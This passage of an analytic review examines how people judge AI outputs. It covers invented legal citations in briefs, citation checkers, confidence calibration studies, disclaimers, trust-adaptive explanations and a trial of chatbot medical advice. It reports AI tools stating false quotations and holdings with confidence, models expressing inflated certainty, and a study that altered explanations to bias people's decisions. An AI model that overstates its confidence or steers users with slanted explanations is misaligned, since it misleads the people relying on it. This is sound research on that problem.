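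Yet the effort and expense of checking don't explain the invented cases well, at least for lawyers with a database subscription, who can look up a citation in moments. The firm in *LNU* had a research service. Effort and expense are a better explanation for people without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query and that free ones have gaps. In Canada, one tribunal described the check as a simple search, which was reasonable because a free public database there covers most recent judgments.

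Lawyers may also skip checking because the work looks as if someone has already checked it. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a defence lawyer's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product on Westlaw, to produce the first draft of a brief. The brief cited real cases, but three quotations did not appear in their sources, and it misstated two holdings, including the one in *Washington*. The lawyer had 40 years' experience and said he was not familiar with the program. He admitted the errors promptly, but the court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It warned that the risk remains even when a trusted company supplies the tool.

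Marketing can add to this impression. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a party who told a court they had relied on Lexis+ AI's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court later fined the attorney $3,500. In *LNU*, the lawyers relied on the firm's policy and assumed that the writers had checked. Lawyers can't depend on their opponents to catch invented authorities either. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports a Mississippi case in which both sides cited them, and the judge removed all four lawyers.

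Lawyers often blame deadlines, and Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which attorneys said they lacked time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Time pressure surely matters, but it is also a convenient excuse. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours working on CoCounsel's draft of the main brief, which should have been enough time to open the two cases he misstated.

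False reassurance seems to explain *LNU* and *Farris* better than cost or deadlines do. However, the evidence is mainly what lawyers told judges who were deciding how to punish them. An experiment could give lawyers the same flawed draft and vary the deadline, the apparent source of the draft and the effort needed to open each case. The number of errors they caught would show which factor matters most.

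### Links, warnings and citation checkers

Links make cases easier to open, and databases also flag decisions that are no longer good law. In an AI tool, however, these flags can make errors harder to detect. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool produce claims based on overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the system removed flagged cases from the citations but left the claims in the text. If so, lawyers could not see the source of the claims most likely to be false.

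Automated checkers look up the citations in a finished draft. Charlotin offers one, and Liu and colleagues tested several on older AI summaries of cases and on excerpts from real briefs with planted errors. A checker built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

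The GPT-5 checker found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Gaps in these databases also cause false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

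False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset were false, which suggests that Claude Code wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the sound ones. In a brief where only 5% of citations were false, about a third of its flags would be correct. A lawyer might still find the tool worthwhile, since dismissing a false alarm usually means opening a case the lawyer had a duty to read anyway. The greater risk is that lawyers treat a clean report as another reason not to read the cases. The test also covered only errors planted in existing citations, so it can't show whether a checker would notice that *Dobbs* was missing.

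## Stated confidence and warnings

Few users will check every answer, so it would help them to know which ones most need checking. An AI system can signal this with a number ("70% confident") or hedged wording ("I am somewhat sure") that changes from one answer to the next. Many chatbots instead show a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", which is the same for right and wrong answers.

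### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the highest probability among the letters A to D as the model's confidence. For a short written answer, they can ask the model whether the answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true". Users rarely see these probabilities, and some companies do not release them for their newest models.

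Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers name the same drug, the confidence is 80%. Ten answers take ten times as much computing as one. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also look certain.

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, warn that the reply may partly reflect the prompt's wording. It can also differ greatly from the token probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers from medical questions and gave the questions to a small version of Meta's Llama 3. The model's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the token probability of its chosen answers was only 28%.

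### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure can be well calibrated and still be useless for finding mistakes. Suppose two AI systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System A states 80% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't show which 20 answers are wrong. System B states 95% confidence in 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 85% in the other 40, of which 23 are right. System B is overconfident about those 40, but a user who checks them will find 17 of its 20 mistakes.

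Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. System A's ECE is 0, and System B's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.575) = 0.11.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and System B scores 0.78.

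### What people infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with users' confidence in them. In the study, 301 American adults each read 40 answers with explanations and rated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old.

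In the first experiment, people saw each model's ordinary explanation. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and in three lengths. The table's figures for model confidence come from token probabilities.

| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
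| | People, ordinary explanation | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC (higher is better) | Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| | People, ordinary explanation | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers picked unusually many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of these right, compared with 85% of a broader sample, so someone who knew roughly how accurate the model usually was would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUC, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones and depends only on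 how they ranked the answers.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. Across the three models, people's AUC for spotting mistakes was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

The "matched wording" rows are promising, but they come from a simulation, not from people using a chatbot that hedged only when it was unsure. People saw the three levels of wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where wording and confidence happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or lower. The researchers chose these cut-offs to give the best results on the same data. Averaged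 over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.203 and its AUC was 0.649, which is still better than with ordinary explanations but by a smaller margin.

Some of the hedged explanations contained more than an expression of uncertainty. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The right answer is velocity, option A, but GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation cast doubt on A and then stated that the correct answer was D. That could lower a reader's confidence in A much more than the words "not sure" alone would.

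Better judgments of the AI did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after seeing the AI's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the AI 39%. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Specialists might know a better answer, and anyone outside an experiment could look it up, so the benefit may be larger in practice.

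### When the confidence label is misleading

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effects of misleading stated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People answered each puzzle alone, saw an "AI" suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The suggestions were scripted, and ten were right. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high confidence when the suggestion was right, or low when it was wrong), misleading on seven and "medium" on five.

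Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The paper calls these labels "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", though calibration strictly describes how well an AI's confidence matches its accuracy over many answers. Even a perfectly calibrated AI gets a fifth of its 80%-confidence answers wrong, and the paper would count those as miscalibrated. The 18-point gap shows how much a misleading label can reduce accuracy on a single answer, compared with a helpful one. Replacing a badly calibrated AI with a well-calibrated one would probably improve accuracy by less, since even the better one would sometimes be confidently wrong.

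The labels had the largest effect on people's use of correct advice. Fregosi and colleagues report odds ratios, which convert only roughly into relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

| Advice | Label | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, user first wrong | High confidence | 60–65% switched to it (RAIR) |
| Correct, user first wrong | Low confidence | 15–20% switched to it (RAIR) |
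| Wrong, user first right | High confidence | about 70% kept their answer (RSR) |
| Wrong, user first right | Low confidence | about 90% kept their answer (RSR) |

An AI that hedges too much could therefore do as much harm as one that hedges too little, at least on tasks where it is better than its users. In a pilot study, participants working alone solved only about a quarter of such puzzles, so following a low-confidence suggestion usually carried little risk. However, every participant saw the same confidence label on a given puzzle, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles rather than the labels.

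People also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), while helpful labels scored only slightly above misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09). Companies that train models on ratings like these may teach the models to sound sure. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this kind of training is one reason models write confident explanations for doubtful answers. *Position* (2026) likewise cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can worsen its calibration.

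### Stated confidence in medicine, law and software

Some recent models are well calibrated on ordinary exam questions. Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Chose "insufficient information" when the correct option was gone |
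|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 78.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 70.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 90.8% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% |

GPT-5 was the best calibrated on the original questions, but it picked a wrong answer about four times in five when no right one was available. This test is a little unfair, since only the right option had been removed and a model could reasonably pick the closest one left. GPT-5's stated confidence fell to 69% on these questions, and it was wrong with high confidence on 18.6% of them, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A user who saw its stated confidence would have had some warning, though not much.

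Newer models can fail in the same way. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to pick the legal holding that fitted a passage, or abstain. When none of the holdings offered was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its ECE was 0.29. Discarding every answer below 90% confidence removed many of these wrong picks, so stated confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. But someone must first find the right threshold using questions with known answers. A lawyer who sees "85%" cannot tell that this is a low score for this model on this task.

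Stated confidence seems less useful for skin conditions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models on photographs taken by patients. When the models gave their top confidence rating of five out of five, dermatologists agreed with Gemini 3 Flash Preview 67% of the time and with GPT-4o mini 47% of the time. Each model's average rating was between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings were only weakly correlated with how sure the dermatologists were (0.05 to 0.18). A clinic that sent a doctor only the cases where the model reported low confidence would therefore miss many that doctors find hard. But the cases doctors find hard aren't necessarily the ones the AI gets wrong, so the correlations alone don't prove that the ratings are useless.

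Results elsewhere are mixed:

- On questions about software development, *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found that every model was overconfident, but also that answers with higher stated confidence were more often right.
- On legal questions, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted answers that were wrong despite a confidence of nine or ten out of ten. They made up 31.7% of all answers from Meta AI, 15.0% from Perplexity and 6.7% from ChatGPT.
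- On the narrow task of judging a writer's age, stated confidence said nothing useful about correctness for five of six leading models, according to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026).

Newer or more accurate models do not always give more reliable confidence ratings. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 general questions, including some that could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, the true chance of being right, would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one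 of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

A model's stated confidence may also depend on how the user asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, whether or not it was correct. A user who wants a less inflated estimate could paste the answer into a new conversation and ask how likely it is to be correct.

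### Explaining why the AI is unsure

A confidence figure alone doesn't tell users what the AI is unsure about, and therefore what to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining the uncertainty would help. (The experiment is also a chapter of Sun's thesis.) They showed 208 members of the public eight claims. Each claim came with a true or false verdict from a small open model, a certainty percentage and two documents that participants could open. One group also read why the model was more or less certain, another read why it had reached its verdict, and the third got no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

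| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

The group shown the explanation of uncertainty used wrong verdicts least often, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Any real benefit is probably small in this setting.

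The quality of the explanations may be partly to blame. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false "with 31% certainty", which a reader might take to mean that the claim was probably true. The percentage came from how the model's probability was spread over the possible verdicts and did not directly estimate the chance that the verdict was right. The explanation then quoted part of a headline as support for the claim. The quoted part was about windmills that will "never generate" the energy invested, but the full headline denied that a professor had ever said this. Some participants in this group found the explanations confusing.

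The documents probably mattered more than the explanations. People reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the certainty figure in 31.0%. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, a far larger share than opened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the documents were one click away on the same page. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that users need something they can verify. Because the documents were available, the experiment can't show whether an explanation of uncertainty would help people who have nothing else to consult.

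Participants used 62.6% of verdicts given with high certainty and 46.5% of those given with low certainty, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty did not indicate that a verdict was correct. People also followed unreliable statements of confidence in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment.

### The same warning on every answer

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better than the usual one-line disclaimer. They assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" below some sample health conversations. The other four groups, 384 people in total, first read cards about the risks of AI, each with an example, such as a chatbot that assumes a person planning a family has a husband. Some groups read about general risks and others about risks specific to health.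 Two of these four groups also read how language models work, for instance that they generate text from probabilities.

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of five, and the health-specific ones lowered it more than the general ones. They also reduced people's preference for AI over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but had no clear effect on the preference for AI as a companion. The account of how models work had no statistically significant effect, although its effect on trust came close to significance (p = 0.071).

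None of this shows that people would rely on AI more appropriately. The participants never had to accept or reject an answer that might be wrong. Those who read the cards were also no more confident about when to use AI (3.85 out of five) than those who saw only the disclaimer (3.97). Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. And because every group saw the one-line disclaimer or something stronger, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer has any effect.

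A warning on every answer is unlikely to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it carries no information about which is which. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The user judges 76 answers correctly, accepting 72 right ones and rejecting 4 wrong ones. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the total falls to 63 + 5 = 68. The user rejects nine more right answers to avoid one more wrong one, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

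A constant warning can still help if it gets people to check answers. If the same user instead checks 20 answers at random, and each check reveals the truth, the expected total rises from 76 to about 81. The improvement comes entirely from the checks, so it depends on whether the user can and will check. A disclosure that students read before using an AI tutor has the same limitation.

More specific warnings can work better because they don't apply equally to everything. A doctor who reads "This tool often gets drug doses wrong" knows which part of an answer to look up. Zhou and colleagues' health cards may have worked a little like this, since they discouraged some uses of AI more than others, although this means people distinguished between tasks, not between right and wrong answers.

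Users seem to want warnings that tell them what to do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which people disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", from which they learned nothing new, and preferred direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy". The survey measured only preferences. An experiment could test whether the wording affects how many wrong answers people catch, by showing each phrase beside the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

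## Explanations and pauses adjusted to the user's trust

Some users ignore warnings, so some designers make people stop and think before they can follow the advice. These pauses take time and annoy people, including those who were already careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested adding an explanation or a pause only when the user's trust was very low or very high.

### Making every user think first

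The selective approach builds on an older one that slows all users down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were correct. Some people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. Others saw it immediately with an explanation.

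People followed wrong suggestions 64% of the time when the suggestions appeared immediately and 48% of the time under the three stricter designs. Yet overall accuracy hardly differed (56% and 57%). The averages imply that the stricter designs lowered accuracy on the meals where the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%.

Users also found the stricter designs more complex and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy mental effort caught significantly more of the AI's errors.

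Experts can react differently. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own. On the findings with the clearest right answers, the radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%).

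Radiologists who answered first took no extra time, with averages of 189 and 191 seconds per image in the two groups. But they changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI, and they found it less useful than the other group did. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so their independence didn't improve their overall results. With so few participants, the small differences in accuracy are uncertain.

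### Less over-reliance without better judgment

Bo and colleagues had all participants answer before seeing GPT-4o's advice, and then compared three ways of changing that advice. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words the model had given a low probability, and the third argued for an answer without naming it. The table gives the results for the law school admission questions. The last column is the share of good advice that people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed, so 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

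| Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without naming the answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced over-reliance, but neither significantly improved the ratio. Only the reminder significantly improved it (p = 0.04), which is surprising because the same sentence appeared with every answer. The reminder may have prompted people to check the argument. But the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio on their other task, estimating how many beans were in a jar.

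When the advice in the bean task left out the final estimate, users had to finish the calculation themselves. They took much longer, and the share of helpful advice that influenced their answer at all fell from 91% to 67%. Users rated all three kinds of changed advice as less helpful than unchanged advice. On the law questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

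### Responding to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to use these interventions only when people were most likely to misjudge advice. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, based on everything they had seen so far. That rating determined what they saw with the next problem.

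| Trust | What the user saw or had to do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A supporting explanation, and a 15-second wait before the final answer | Get a doubtful user to consider the advice |
| 5–8 | Nothing extra | |
| 9–10 | A counter-explanation with one or two reasons the AI might be wrong or, in a separate experiment, a 10-second pause | Get a trusting user to question the advice |

The laypeople had university degrees and answered school science questions with two options. The doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Each experimental group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. In most experiments the AI was simulated and gave the right answer 71% of the time, though some laypeople saw an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time. Laypeople working alone got 67% of the questions right, and doctors 74%.

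A preliminary experiment without the interventions showed why trust might matter. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

### What the 38% and 20% measure

The paper's summary reports up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and a 20% improvement in accuracy. The two figures come from different experiments and cover only cases in which the user had extreme trust and initially disagreed with the AI. The ranges below cover doctors and both groups of laypeople, and the figures appear to be percentage points.

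| Change | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance down 13–31 | Over-reliance down 10–23 |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38 | Down 19–36 |
| Final accuracy | Up 10–19 | Up 8–20 |

"Total inappropriate reliance" is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate, so it can reach 200%. When the user and the AI disagree on a question with two options, one of them must be right, so every inappropriate decision is a wrong answer. If each is right in about half of these cases, a 38-point fall in total inappropriate reliance raises accuracy by 19 points. The two headline figures therefore largely reflect the same kind of improvement on different scales. Supporting explanations helped most when laypeople used the overconfident AI, so the 38% is probably not a result for doctors.

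The effect on a user's overall score would be much smaller. If laypeople and the AI made errors independently, they would disagree on about 43% of the questions. If trust was low in a quarter of those cases, a 19-point gain in that quarter would add only about two points to the overall score.

The comparison is also less reliable than one from a typical randomised experiment. A good explanation can raise someone's trust and so remove them from the low-trust cases, leaving a different mix of people than in the control group. When the researchers averaged the results by person, the trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough cases at extreme levels of trust to be counted.

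Oddly, people in at least one group must have accepted more correct advice after reading an argument against it, because counter-explanations reduced total inappropriate reliance by more than they reduced over-reliance. Perhaps people read more carefully, but this should be tested in a larger experiment.

The timing of explanations seems to matter. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation every time became less accurate, and counter-explanations helped less when shown every time than when shown only at high trust. Two-sided explanations shown every time have a similar drawback, since they can make people doubt correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them. *When AI Persuades* (2026) also reports that repeated exposure to misleading explanations gradually lowers trust, and that people who start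 with high trust are among the most vulnerable to them.

The pauses were tested only on laypeople, with mixed results. Making trusting users wait ten seconds after seeing the answer reduced over-reliance. Showing distrustful users an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the answer did not help.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the adjusted explanations with a real model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and 60 laypeople. When trust was low, under-reliance was 44.4% with the explanations and 65.1% without them. When trust was high, over-reliance was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without. Accuracy across these cases was 67.8% with the explanations and 58.4% without.

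These adjustments depended on users reporting their trust. The researchers tried five ways of estimating it from the record of earlier problems, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings. None scored above 0.5 for detecting high or low trust. A method would score 0.5 if it found half of the real cases and was right in half of those it flagged. Asking users is more practical, since people who gave ratings were about as accurate as people who didn't (61.9% and 60.2%). But users in the experiment learned the right answer after every problem, while a doctor may wait weeks to learn the right diagnosis or never learn it.

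### Splitting the advice by input

A user's trust rating doesn't show whether the AI's next answer is right. Another approach is to show users how the AI judged different parts of the evidence, in the hope that conflicting judgments will alert them to a mistake.

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each price from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones.

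| Separate verdicts | Correct advice followed, combined only → split | Wrong advice rejected, combined only → split |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Splitting the verdict made people follow more correct advice but catch fewer mistakes. This happened only when the separate verdicts agreed, and visible disagreement changed almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as confirmation.

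In ordinary use, agreement between the two verdicts might be a useful sign, but both came from the same model and could share the same mistake. In this experiment, the split raised the share of right decisions by 3.8 percentage points when the verdicts agreed, because the AI was usually right. If people accepted the advice at the same rates but the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, the split would do more harm than good.

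Nobody told participants what it meant when the separate verdicts conflicted. The researchers suggest showing the verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict implies about the AI's reliability. That would help only if conflicts predict errors.

### Whether adjusting to trust is steering

One objection to Srinivasan and Thomason's method is that it chooses arguments for their effect on the user. In most of the experiments, GPT-4o wrote the explanations and was told to make a convincing case for each option "even if you don't believe" it was correct. In one case, the AI correctly diagnosed acute laryngitis in a seven-year-old boy with a fever, a changed voice and pain around the right tonsil. In the supporting explanation, hoarseness was a hallmark of laryngitis and the tonsil pain was further evidence. In the counter-explanation, the pain was a possible sign of tonsillitis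 or pharyngitis, and the hoarseness was less pronounced than is usual in laryngitis. A doctor would read one or the other depending only on the trust rating they had just given.

The same kind of technique can also be misused. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a model to predict how people respond to explanations that score the importance of each piece of information. They then changed the scores to push people towards chosen decisions, without changing the AI's recommendation. Changes meant to help people improved accuracy in three of four tasks, while changes meant to introduce bias made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four, including predicting who would reoffend. In both cases, participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones.

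Srinivasan and Thomason say they don't intend to manipulate anyone, and recommend telling users that the system tracks their trust. Disclosure would partly address the concern about manipulation, but none of these experiments tested whether the method still works when users know about it. A plain pause is easier to defend because it contains no argument, though the "AI is thinking" message is harder to justify because the AI was doing no extra thinking.

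The method also assumes that extreme trust is a mistake, but Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust in a very accurate AI is reasonable. Suppose counter-explanations make users reject 14 more of every 100 wrong answers, as in the Llama test, but also 2 more of every 100 correct ones. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, users avoid 2.8 errors and make 1.6 new ones, but if it is right in 95, they avoid 0.7 and make 1.9.

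To do better, the system needs a way to estimate which answers are wrong. Li and Yin's helpful version estimated which decision was right by combining the AI's answer with a person's independent answer. But a system that could reliably identify its wrong answers could correct them instead of adjusting its arguments to the user's trust.

Adjusting to trust therefore makes most sense when the system detects signs that an answer may be wrong but can't determine whether it is. The Llama test came close to this. The model attempted each question ten times, and trusting users saw a counter-argument only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. The counter-argument came from those attempts, so its appearance gave users some information about the answer as well as responding to their trust.

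## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the question and participants only had to judge the answer. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms must also decide what to tell it, and then whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this whole process with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Those who used a chatbot chose the right kind of care no more often than those who used a search engine or whatever else they would normally use.

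### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right kind of care for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose an option and named the conditions they had considered. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

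The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group that could use any source they would use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

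| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Participant names one | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | a little under half |
| Model alone picks the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |
| Participant picks the right care | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | about 43% |

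The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, and all tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

The models working alone had the advantage of reading a doctor's orderly description, but they still picked the right care only 56.3% of the time on average. Even someone who told the chatbot everything and followed its advice exactly would have chosen the wrong care in more than four cases out of ten. The models were much better at naming an illness than at judging its urgency.

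In Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter makes a common defence of chatbots, arguing that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. That may be true, but the trial's control group had better sources of advice than a relative. Chatbots may help more in places without a good public health website.

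### One headache, two answers

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Two participants described the case to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

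The missing detail matters because a sudden start is a typical sign of this kind of bleed, but a layperson has little reason to know that. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

The user was not entirely to blame, though. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. GPT-4o had enough information to recommend urgent care, or at least to ask when the pain had started.

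Participants also left some of the chatbots' correct suggestions out of their answers. Across the trial, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

A relevant condition appeared in a smaller share of GPT-4o's conversations with users than of the cases the model handled alone, a drop of 29 percentage points. The share was at least another 31 points lower in the users' final answers. A chatbot that asked better questions could prevent the first drop but not necessarily the second.

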